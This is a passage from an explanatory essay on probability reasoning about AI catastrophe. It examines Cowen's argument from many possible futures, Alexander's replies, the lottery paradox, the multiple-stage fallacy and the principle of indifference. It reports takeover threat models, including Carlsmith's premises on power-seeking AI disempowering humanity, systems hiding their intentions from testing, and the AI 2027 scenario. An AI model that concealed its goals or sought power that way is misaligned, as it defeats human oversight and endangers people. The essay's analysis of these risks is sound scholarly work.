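# Does the number of possible AI futures make catastrophe unlikely?

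## What is the argument from many possible futures?

Researchers, economists and philosophers disagree about whether advanced AI could bring about a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster caused by AI. Most of the dispute is about what goals AI systems would have, whether their makers could control them, and how fast they would improve, but part of it is about prediction. Some writers argue that nobody can foresee where such a disruptive technology will lead, that the future could go in many ways, and that each of those ways, including catastrophe, is improbable. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require any view about how AI works. If it succeeds, readers can reject many technical arguments for worry without having to assess them.

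Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave a much-discussed version on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in March 2023. Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) opens with the thought that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", physically safe and without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end the calm. The argument about risk then runs roughly like this:

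1. Nobody at the start of the printing era, or of the fossil fuel era, had much idea of the changes to come.
2. AI is a change of that size, so nobody can foresee its effects beyond the short term.
3. The right attitude is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".
4. Existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

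Cowen means the "nobody" in step 2 literally. He applies it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer he treats as the model of the extreme pessimist; and your next-door neighbor. He also advises against answering the pessimists on their own terms, because arguing about their premises one at a time means accepting that the far future can be argued about.

The first two steps are plausible, at least for the details of history. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted the Wars of Religion, or that Lenin, Hitler and Mao would be published writers. (These are Cowen's own examples of what printing brought, and he says he would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat".) The problem is the phrase "specific scenarios". A story in which a particular company's system escapes in a particular year and kills everyone with a particular virus is a specific scenario, and it is surely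 unlikely. But "AI kills everyone, by some route or other" is a much broader claim, which covers every lethal scenario, including those nobody has thought of. Cowen moves from the narrow kind of claim to the broad kind between steps 3 and 4 without saying so, and the main question is whether that move is legitimate.

Cowen's agnosticism also conflicts somewhat with the rest of the post, because he thinks the good from radical technological change will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a long-range forecast. He could fairly reply that he is forecasting only the overall balance and leaving the particulars open, but then someone else could forecast a bad balance in the same way.

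Cowen calls AI catastrophe "distant", a word he applies to every possible future, and gives no probability for it. He supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures. His advice to "take the plunge" rests partly on the improbability of disaster and partly on a separate claim that the old stability is ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option. He also thinks pessimists talk themselves into gloom because destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future.

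Since then, Cowen has repeated the conclusion more often than the argument. The online magazine The Free Press reprinted his essay in early May 2023 with the reasoning unchanged. That same month he appeared on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he asked people worried about AI for a more convincing case and objected that they would give up freedom to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". Many of them would agree that the risk is far from certain. In August 2026, again in The Free Press, Cowen asked what could stop or significantly slow AI and answered "Not much", a later version of his claim about stasis.

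In another post from August 2026, *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen makes a different argument against people who worry about AI catastrophe. The journalist Tom Chivers had explained that he does not bet against the stock market because his median expectation is that AI boosts the economy enormously. He also sees a non-trivial chance that AI kills everyone, but a bet that pays out only once everyone is dead is worth nothing. Cowen replies that one can own shares and still spend five or ten thousand dollars a year on put options, which gain value when prices fall. He argues that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would include a period of great alarm before the end, when the options would pay well. Few worriers buy them, and Cowen suggests this may be because deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

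This is at best evidence about how firmly the worriers believe what they say, and people fail to buy insurance for many reasons. It also fits poorly with radical agnosticism, because you would have to know quite a lot about the bad futures to say that most of them give enough warning for a profitable trade.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered the original post in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that AI will be fine because we have no idea how it could go. Alexander thinks people had been making the same mistake for years about when powerful AI would arrive. They didn't know the date, took that as a reason to think it was far off, and then progress was faster than most people expected.

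Nobody would accept the inference when it is stated this baldly, and Alexander admits he has trouble finding the strong version. He tries three reconstructions. The first is that Cowen may be relying on a base rate. Hardly anything ever kills off humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't either. Alexander answers that people can pick whichever past cases suit them. The second is that Cowen may be treating an unproven danger as no danger. In response, Alexander recalls the early weeks of the coronavirus, when, by his account, doctors found no study showing that the virus could pass between humans and told people to relax, though no study showed that it couldn't. When evidence is missing on both sides, Alexander says, you still have to make a best guess, and zero is rarely a good one. The point is sound, but I doubt it applies to Cowen, who calls the risk distant but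 never says it is zero.

On the remaining reading, Cowen is counting possibilities. There are many, say a hundred, and dying is only one of them, so the chance that we die is 1 percent.

Alexander shows what is wrong with this argument by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen. The aliens might be peaceful and keen to share their technology, or they might be scientists who want to study us, missionaries, or customers for our uranium. They might be long dead. They might like temperatures of 800 degrees Fahrenheit and be heading for Venus. If the list grows to ninety-nine harmless endings and one in which the aliens kill everybody, the counting method puts the danger at 1 percent. Adding another hundred or so harmless endings lowers it to below half a percent.

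Inventing harmless endings, such as one where the aliens are missionaries, doesn't make the ship any safer. The same method can also make the danger look larger. Suppose we keep the ninety-nine harmless endings but split the lethal one into twenty, such as the aliens killing us for the planet's metals, out of fear of a future rival, or by accident while braking. Now 20 of the 119 endings are lethal, and the method puts the danger at about 17 percent.

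Alexander says the error is assuming that the items on the list are equally specific and equally likely. His example is a religion that obliges the aliens to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years. That scenario covers more or less one story, while "the aliens want to study us" covers thousands, so giving the two equal weight is a mistake even before considering the lethal ending.

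This criticism may only partly apply to Cowen. He never mentions a hundred possibilities or says that they deserve equal shares, and Alexander says only that this is "sort of" how he interprets the passage. Cowen comes closest when he says that one can put AI risk "on a par" with the other distant possibilities. He could also object that the starship is a bad comparison, because humanity has long experience of new technologies and none of alien visitors. But that would be an argument from experience, not from the number of possible futures. The starship comparison doesn't show that AI is dangerous, either. It shows only that counting possible futures is a bad way to estimate a probability, whether the estimate comes out high or low.

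### Dividing up the future

A few terms make the fault easier to describe. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A partition is a list of outcomes, called cells, of which exactly one will happen. The simplest partition here has two cells, catastrophe and no catastrophe. We can split "no catastrophe" into four: AI progress stalls; AI becomes a useful but ordinary technology; AI transforms the economy while people stay in charge; anything else short of catastrophe. That makes five cells in total. Splitting cells into more detailed ones is called refining the partition, and merging them into broader ones is called coarsening it.

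Catastrophe covers the same futures on both lists, and we learn nothing about AI by moving from one list to the other. Refining the list does no harm in itself. Someone whose credence in catastrophe is 0.33 can keep it there and divide the remaining 0.67 among the four cells that replace "everything else", in whatever proportions seem right.

The probability of catastrophe changes only if someone redistributes the whole probability according to the number of cells. The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when there is no reason to favor one over another, can seem to justify this. Under this rule, catastrophe gets a probability of one half on the two-cell list, one fifth on the five-cell list, and, on a list of a hundred, the 1 percent in Alexander's reconstruction. Philosophers have long debated whether some version of the rule can survive this kind of problem.

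Alexander uses something like the two-cell list when he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, but he doesn't derive his own figure for AI this way. In 2023 he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, a judgment he reached after thinking about the question for a long time. He pressed Cowen to say whether "distant possibility" means 33 percent, the 5 to 10 percent that he reports as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers, or 1 percent. He suspects that the phrase lets Cowen sound open-minded about the risk while telling people not to worry about it. Neither the Free Press reprint nor the post about put options gives a figure.

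In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gives a 20 percent chance, at the current level of corporate effort on safety, that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate the human population. (After that point, people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted this.) If those AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30 percent chance that they, or something else along the way, will permanently curtail its potential. The 20 percent answers a different question from his earlier 33 percent, so it isn't simply a downward revision. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a skeptical reply from November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) writes that Alexander puts the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, without noting this difference.

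### Four claims to keep apart

The exchange between Cowen and Alexander mixes several claims that could be true or false independently. One is the logical claim that catastrophe is improbable because every particular future is improbable. This doesn't require the futures to be equally likely, and depends only on the step from individual catastrophic futures to the whole class of them. Another is the counting claim that catastrophe deserves a small probability because it is one possibility among many. This claim requires the possibilities to be equally likely, or nearly so, and is the one the starship list is meant to challenge.

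An appeal to base rates is a different argument because it uses evidence. Humanity survived fire, printing and fossil fuels, and someone might consider that considerable evidence against an AI catastrophe even if they rejected any argument based on counting futures.

The final claim is about how to act without probabilities. Perhaps nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of these futures is, and people have to decide on other grounds. Much of Cowen's case for going ahead with AI is of this kind. He thinks the stable world is ending whatever anyone does about AI, and that we may as well gain something from the disruption.

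## If every detailed future is improbable, how probable can catastrophe be?

Suppose Cowen is right that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. Catastrophe is a set of many such scenarios. Only one detailed future will happen, so the probability of catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of the scenarios in the set. This property, called additivity, holds for any credences that obey the ordinary rules of probability.

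Suppose there are 1,000 possible detailed futures, exactly one of which will happen, and for simplicity that each has a probability of 0.1 percent. If one of them is catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. If 50 are, it is 5 percent, and if 400 are, it is 40 percent. Each detailed future is equally improbable in all three cases, so we can't infer the probability of catastrophe from the improbability of each future.

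"No catastrophe" is also a set of detailed futures, each just as improbable as the catastrophic ones. If a set were improbable whenever all its members were, catastrophe and no catastrophe would both be improbable, which is impossible because one of them has to happen.

### A proof with coin tosses

The same point holds without equal shares. Let p be anyone's credence in catastrophe, however they arrived at it. If we toss n fair coins unrelated to AI, we can describe each future by whether there is a catastrophe and by the exact sequence of heads and tails.

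There are 2ⁿ possible sequences, each with probability 1/2ⁿ. Because the coins are unrelated to AI, the cell "catastrophe, with this sequence" has probability p/2ⁿ, and "no catastrophe, with this sequence" has probability (1 − p)/2ⁿ. Neither can be larger than 1/2ⁿ, but the probabilities of the 2ⁿ catastrophic cells still add up to p.

With ten coins, each cell has a probability below 0.1 percent. A pessimist whose credence in catastrophe is 90 percent gives about 0.088 percent to each catastrophic cell and 0.01 percent to each harmless one. An optimist at 1 percent gives about 0.001 percent to each catastrophic cell and 0.097 percent to each harmless one. Both can say that every detailed future is improbable, and adding coins makes each cell as improbable as anyone likes. The improbability of every detailed future is therefore compatible with every value of p. Counting cells doesn't settle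 p either, because half of them are catastrophic for both the pessimist and the optimist.

The same point applies even if, as a defender of Cowen could object, he meant details that matter rather than coin tosses. The year, the company involved and the government that reacts first will all split a catastrophic future into more specific ones as easily as they split a harmless one. If we ignore these details too and keep only the broad differences, we get a short list of outcomes, and it is no longer obvious that every one of them is improbable.

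From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* also uses coin tosses, in this case to argue for very low risk. It objects to the habit of giving unprecedented disasters at least a 1 percent chance, because probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that 20 coins all land heads is below one in a million. That is true, but every other sequence of 20 tosses is equally improbable, and the probability of at least ten heads is about 59 percent. To use the example against AI risk, you would need a reason to think that catastrophe is more like all heads than like at least ten heads. The post's reason is that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions ran into diminishing returns, a claim that has to be judged on the historical evidence.

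### The missing premise

The inference would be valid with a further premise that limits the number of catastrophic cells. If no cell has a probability above ε and at most k cells are catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is at most k × ε. For example, if no cell has a probability above 0.1 percent and at most 50 are catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe is at most 5 percent.

The remaining difficulty is bounding k. Making the futures more detailed doesn't help, because each split that lowers ε also raises the number of catastrophic cells. In the coin example, k × ε never falls below p, however many coins we toss. A low bound requires a reason to think catastrophe takes up only a small part of the possibilities, and that reason has to be about AI, or at least about predictions of this type.

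Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came close to giving such a reason in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's 2021 forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Rob Bensinger had commented that giving disaster a 5 percent probability is as confident a prediction as giving it 95 percent. Christiano replied that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical once X is a specific event. He wrote that most things as specific as humans building an AI that outmaneuvers and permanently disempowers them "just don't happen". In his view, we take this one seriously because of a special argument for it, so we should ask how likely that argument is to be right.

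Christiano's argument is better than the inference from improbable details because it concerns the outline of the event. But how specific an event seems depends partly on the wording. A good outcome can be described specifically, as "humans stay in charge of machines that outthink them", and a catastrophe vaguely, as "something goes permanently wrong because of AI". Christiano's claim is a generalization about which sorts of prediction tend to come true, and it needs support from a track record.

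### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described a puzzle with the same structure in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is reasonable to believe anything whose probability is at least 99 percent. Then it is reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Suppose also that if it is reasonable to believe each of two claims, it is reasonable to believe both together. Repeating this step makes it reasonable to believe that every ticket will lose, although we know that one will win.

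Kyburg gave up the rule for combining beliefs. On his view you can believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. The lesson carries over directly to AI. If 400 of our 1,000 futures are catastrophic, you can reasonably dismiss each of the 400, but the claim that none of them will happen is only 60 percent probable. Anyone who goes from the separate dismissals to a confident belief in safety is relying on the rule that fails in the lottery. (Ignoring small risks one at a time is the practical version of the mistake.)

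Some philosophers have kept the combining rule but made belief depend on the question. In Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, all of a person's beliefs must follow from a single claim whose probability stays above one half whatever they learn that is compatible with it. What they could learn depends on how the possibilities are partitioned. If the only possibilities are "ticket 7 wins" and "ticket 7 loses", then "ticket 7 loses" passes the test easily. If each ticket's win is a separate possibility, it fails, because the person might learn that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8, and the probability that ticket 7 loses would drop to exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to any claim that rules out even one ticket, so with 1,000 separate possibilities, the person can believe only that some ticket will win.

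For AI, this has the odd result that listing more harmless futures can make it harder to believe in safety, whereas someone who counts possibilities would find it easier. Someone whose credence in catastrophe is 5 percent can believe, on the two-cell list, that there will be no catastrophe. A longer list might split "no catastrophe" into 950 futures of 0.1 percent each and leave catastrophe whole. If they then learned that the outcome was either catastrophe or one particular harmless future, the probability of safety would fall to about 2 percent. So on the longer list they can't reasonably believe that there will be no catastrophe, even though their credence in safety is still 95 percent.

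More recently, Ben Holguín, and Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern, have compared belief to guessing. A good guess balances being probable against being informative, and how informative it is depends on the question. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 40 percent and six harmless outcomes have 10 percent each. Your best single guess about which of the seven will happen is catastrophe, but your best guess about whether there will be a catastrophe is no.

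On both theories, what it is reasonable to believe depends on how the possibilities are partitioned, but the probabilities stay the same. "I don't believe any of these scenarios" may be a good answer to the question of which scenario will happen, but it doesn't tell us how large the risk is.

### Why a detailed story is less probable than its outline

Cowen's argument is right that adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, and usually makes it less so. A daughter is less likely to drop out of college to join a circus than to drop out at all.

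*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, contains many such details. A fictional company called OpenBrain finishes Agent-1, which is great at helping with AI research, in late 2025. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and by September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. In the darker of the two endings, by 2035 the machines have covered the Earth with laboratories and data centers. Bioengineered humanlike creatures sit in offices and approve of everything, while humans survive only as stored genomes and brain scans.

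In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 story "a house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it needs eight things to happen, gave each a 5 percent chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight is then about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 26 billion. Marcus concluded that the chance of domesticated creatures replacing us within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. He also mentioned Linda, a character invented by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. After reading that Linda had been a politically active student, many people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

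The argument works well enough against the scenario as written, whether or not the 5 percent estimates are right. But it doesn't tell us how likely catastrophe is, because most of the ways the scenario could fail would still leave people in danger. Marcus says that if one of the longshots is late, the whole timeline moves back. His multiplication counts a world where Agent-2 arrives in 2029 as a failure of the scenario, though that world could end the same way. The outline of a story is at least as probable as the detailed version, so *AI 2027* can be very improbable even if extinction is likely. Marcus doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks we are unprepared for superhuman AI, says he can't promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten years, and worries about what people will do with it.

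### Chains and lists of routes

Marcus's calculation treats the future as a chain of steps that must all happen. But when there are several routes to catastrophe, any one of them is enough. If six required steps are independent and each has a probability of 50 percent, the probability that all of them happen is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. If six routes are independent and each has a probability of only 11 percent, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50 percent.

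Independence matters a great deal in both calculations. The table shows how far the answers can move without it.

| | Each item | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six required steps | 50% | 1.6% | 0% | 50% |
| Six sufficient routes | 11% | 50% | 11% | 66% |

The chain's probability reaches 50 percent when the steps all happen together or not at all. The list's probability falls to 11 percent when the routes completely overlap, and rises to 66 percent when no two of them can happen together. For a chain, we can avoid the problem by estimating the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer whether or not the steps are independent.

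Carlsmith, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021. He asks whether highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works will take power from humans in ways nobody intended. Each credence below assumes the premises above it.

| By 2070 | Credence | Running product |
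|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
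| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for the low numbers. For premise 3, he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before deployment, unless the systems successfully hide their intentions. For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, very far short of humanity losing control of the world.

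Carlsmith asks readers to treat the result as tentative. In the 2021 discussion, he said that trying low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 0.1 percent to 40 percent, though in the later version of the report the low end is about 1 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall probability to more than 10 percent, but he did not change the probabilities of the six premises.

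### Is it a fallacy to multiply the stages?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that AI is likely to end in disaster, thought that 5 percent was much too low and blamed the method. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. You list the stages on the way to some outcome, give each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiply them to get a small number. This can make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen.

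The standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four of them by late March, when Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two and prediction markets implied 75 percent.

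Arbital lists several errors that can contribute to the multiple stage fallacy. People forget to condition on the earlier stages, or they condition but don't change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprising success. They overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to skip the contested convention that was supposed to be the sixth stage. People also prefer middling probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the overall probability. In his original statement, which Jeff Kaufman reproduced in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky considered the first error the most important.

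The example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If we replace Silver's combined 25 percent for the last two stages with the markets' 75 percent and keep his estimates for the first four, Trump's chance in August 2015 rises from 1.6 percent to 4.7 percent, which is three times as high but still a forecast that he would lose. Arbital concedes that a low estimate in advance might have been reasonable.

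Multiplication itself is valid, and correct conditional probabilities give the same answer with six stages or sixty. But when a likely outcome is divided into many stages, those probabilities have to be very high. If an outcome really has a 90 percent chance, six equally likely stages on the way to it must each have more than 98 percent. Someone who isn't comfortable giving any stage more than 90 percent can't get the total above about 53 percent, however strong the evidence.

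Soares applied this to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He argued that trying to look reasonably uncertain about n steps tends to push the answer toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, but this is weak evidence that the number of steps shaped his estimate, since many honest estimates would fall in that range too. Carlsmith had also tried a three-premise version, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. But he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so the match doesn't show that his estimate was independent of the number of steps.

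The more interesting part of Soares's criticism is that the stages may share a cause. If the world has already surprised us by passing the first stages, something is probably driving it through all of them, and the later stages should look much more likely. For example, suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where each of six stages has a 90 percent chance of happening and one where each has a 10 percent chance. Each stage considered alone then has a 50 percent chance, but the chance of all six is about 27 percent, compared with 1.6 percent if the stages were independent.

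Carlsmith accepted some of this. He had been thinking about raising his probability for premise 5, because a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may well be one where it goes on to take over. But he saw no obvious link between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. He also insisted that some predictions really are chains, whose parts should be estimated separately and multiplied. His example was a prediction that on New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you. For the Trump case, he suggested making the common cause a separate premise and asking how likely it is that Trump is a really effective campaigner. Christiano gave similar advice in the 2021 discussion. I think this is the best fix proposed, because it keeps the multiplication and states the correlation explicitly, so people can argue about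 it.

Forecasters also have practical reasons to use stages. Gregory Lewis wrote in the same discussion that good forecasters often break questions into steps, though he couldn't remember using more than four. He thought that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events in geopolitics, and that asking what else would have to follow usually lowers their estimates.

The same habit can also inflate a risk. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, criticized a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages and reached a 2.6 percent chance of disaster from misaligned AI. Harms imagined applying the method to survival. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in each of a hundred years, and 99 percent sounds modest and sensible for a year such as 2093. Multiplying the yearly probabilities gives a 37 percent chance of survival, and therefore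 a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

### Are there many routes to disaster?

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe, rather than survival, as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. He suggested reversing this. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers approach the problem seriously and competently. Credences of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put survival at 22.5 percent, though Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raised a related worry in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that asking how we might avoid catastrophe, instead of how we would reach a state where it is extremely unlikely, may bias everyone's estimates of the risk downward.

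Which outcome requires a chain of conditions, survival or disaster, is partly a factual question. If disaster needs all six of Carlsmith's premises, survival needs only one of them to be false. Survival can require several things only if disaster can also happen when some of the premises are false. Carlsmith agrees that it can, since someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also leaves out disasters that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using obedient AI to do terrible things. Harms also mentions misuse, as well as humans being gradually outcompeted and dangers nobody has thought of. An estimate of catastrophe from any cause would have to include all of these.

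Carlsmith and Soares disagree mostly about AI, rather than about missing routes or the number of stages. Carlsmith doubted that missing routes made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, and if they made up exactly half, his estimate would rise from 5 percent to about 10. Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the same three premises that gave Carlsmith 5 percent, and got 77 percent. With the six-premise version, he got 69 percent. Adding stages lowered his estimate, as he had warned it would, but by much less than the gap between him and Carlsmith.

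Some arguments that an outcome can be reached by many routes support only one step of a longer argument. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says that many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, would "individually suffice" for AI with human-level scientific skill to quickly outperform humans. If that is right, we can be confident about this step even if we are unsure about each advantage. We would still need to ask whether the AI wanted anything harmful.

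*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of routes have their own version of the multiple-stage problem. Ten independent routes at 10 percent each make disaster 65 percent likely, and twenty make it 88 percent likely. Someone reluctant to give any route less than 10 percent can therefore get close to certainty by thinking of more routes. One reader of the From the New World post, who reached a low but real risk by adding up several scenarios, wondered whether each scenario's probability was justified or reflected only a reluctance to write zero.

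Overlap between routes to catastrophe makes their combined probability even harder to calculate. A new route adds to the total only the probability that it leads to disaster when none of the routes already on the list does. Good control over AI might close many routes at once, in which case their probabilities shouldn't simply be added together. But closing one route can open another. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties may help with some dangers, while the danger of concentrated power may call for spreading AI more widely. If the worlds that are safe from one disaster are the ones most exposed to the other, the combined risk is higher than it would be if the routes were independent.

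## Can ignorance alone supply the probabilities?

Additivity lets us calculate the probability of catastrophe from the probabilities of each catastrophic future, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. The counting claim gets them from the principle of indifference, which gives every future on the list an equal probability. An event's ignorance prior is the probability it gets this way before we consider any evidence, and it equals the event's share of the cells. The method seems to need no knowledge, which would suit someone who thinks AI is too disruptive to predict.

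Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classical version in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. To find the probability of an event, you break the situation into equally possible cases, count those in which the event happens, and divide by the total. Equally possible cases are ones that "we may be equally undecided about". Two coin tosses, for example, can come out in four ways: two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, or two tails. Three include a head, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

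Laplace also made a remark that resembles Cowen's. Suppose that one of three or more events must occur, and that nothing leads us to expect one rather than another. Then any event you pick will probably not occur, because several cases exclude it and only one favors it. This is right if the cases are equally possible. When they aren't, Laplace wrote, we first have to determine how possible each one is, which he called one of the most delicate points in probability theory.

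The coin example shows why deciding which cases are equally likely is delicate. Jean d'Alembert, an older contemporary of Laplace, considered the probability of getting at least one head in two tosses. He stopped tossing once a head appeared, so he counted three cases: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails. Two of the three include a head, which gives a probability of 2/3. His list is complete and its cases don't overlap, but he was wrong to treat them as equally likely, because heads on the first toss covers two of Laplace's four cases.

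### Why equal shares look fair

The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gave the principle of indifference its modern name and then attacked it at length. People still find the principle attractive because, if you assign equal probabilities, you don't have to explain why you favor one possibility over another. Suppose one of three sealed boxes contains a prize, and you give the first box 60 percent and the others 20 percent each. If someone asks why the second box is less likely than the first, you have no answer.

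In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), the philosopher of science John Norton considers the principle of indifference close to a platitude, since without a difference in reasons there should be no difference in belief. He also discusses the physicist E. T. Jaynes's argument that if you have no idea which of several outcomes will happen, your beliefs should stay the same when someone swaps the outcomes' labels. Only equal probabilities stay the same under every swap.

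The principle has had some success in practice too. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes a problem that the Comte de Buffon solved in the eighteenth century. You drop a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines that are two needle lengths apart. If every distance from the nearest line and every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32 percent. People who ran the experiment reported excellent agreement with this figure, although van Fraassen mentions serious doubts about the reliability of some trials.

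But we know a lot about needles and floors from watching things fall, and we have no reason to think that a floor steers needles toward its lines. Norton similarly argues that a die's physical symmetry is a better guide to the probabilities than our indifference. Someone who doesn't know that a die is loaded is just as undecided between its faces as someone holding a fair one, but the loaded die will still land on some faces more often than others. No one has found a physical symmetry in a list of AI futures, so giving them equal probabilities would have to rest on indecision alone.

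### Three lists of AI futures

Now apply the rule to AI, with no evidence about which outcome to expect:

| List | Catastrophic cells | All cells | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Catastrophe; 99 kinds of harmless future | 1 | 100 | 1/100 |
| 99 kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 99 | 100 | 99/100 |

Catastrophe covers the same futures on all three lists. So if a person has no reason to favor any cell on any list, the principle requires three different credences in the same event.

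The problem is general. Equal division over a partition with m cells gives each cell a probability of 1/m. Suppose the first cell is then split into n₁ pieces, the second into n₂, and so on, for a total of N pieces. Equal division over the pieces gives the first cell n₁/N, the second n₂/N, and so on. These match the original probabilities only if every cell was split into the same number of pieces, so no assignment of probabilities can be uniform over both a partition and an uneven refinement of it. (Coin tosses avoided this problem because they split catastrophe and its absence equally finely.) With c catastrophic cells and h harmless ones, catastrophe gets c/(c + h), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1 depending on the choice of c and h. For example, 33 catastrophic cells and 67 harmless ones give Alexander's 33 percent.

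Someone who knows nothing about the outcomes has no reason to start with one list of futures rather than another. A defender might say that you can't be indifferent over all the lists at once. If you think catastrophe is as likely as no catastrophe, you can consistently hold that it is more likely than any one of the 99 harmless futures, which share the other half of the probability. But it is equally justified to start with the longer list and treat its hundred futures as equally likely, which gives catastrophe a probability of only 1%.

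Keynes gave the example of a man whose country we don't know. If we have no information about areas or populations, the man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. By the same rule, he is as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the first two judgments together make the British Isles twice as likely as France. Keynes thought it implausible that the number of names we know for a region's parts could be evidence about its population. Likewise, the number of harmless AI futures we can name isn't evidence that catastrophe is unlikely.

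### Cubes, chords and arrival dates

Van Fraassen's best-known example leads to a similar contradiction without splitting one side into 99 pieces and leaving the other whole. A factory makes iron cubes with edges no longer than 2 centimeters, and that is all we know. What is the probability that one of its cubes has an edge of at most 1 centimeter?

The edge can be anything up to 2 centimeters, and cubes with an edge of at most 1 centimeter take up half of that range, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But we could have described the same cubes by the area of a face, which can be anything up to 4 square centimeters. Their faces are at most 1 square centimeter, a quarter of the range, so the answer is 1/4. Their volume is at most 1 cubic centimeter out of a possible 8, so by volume the answer is 1/8.

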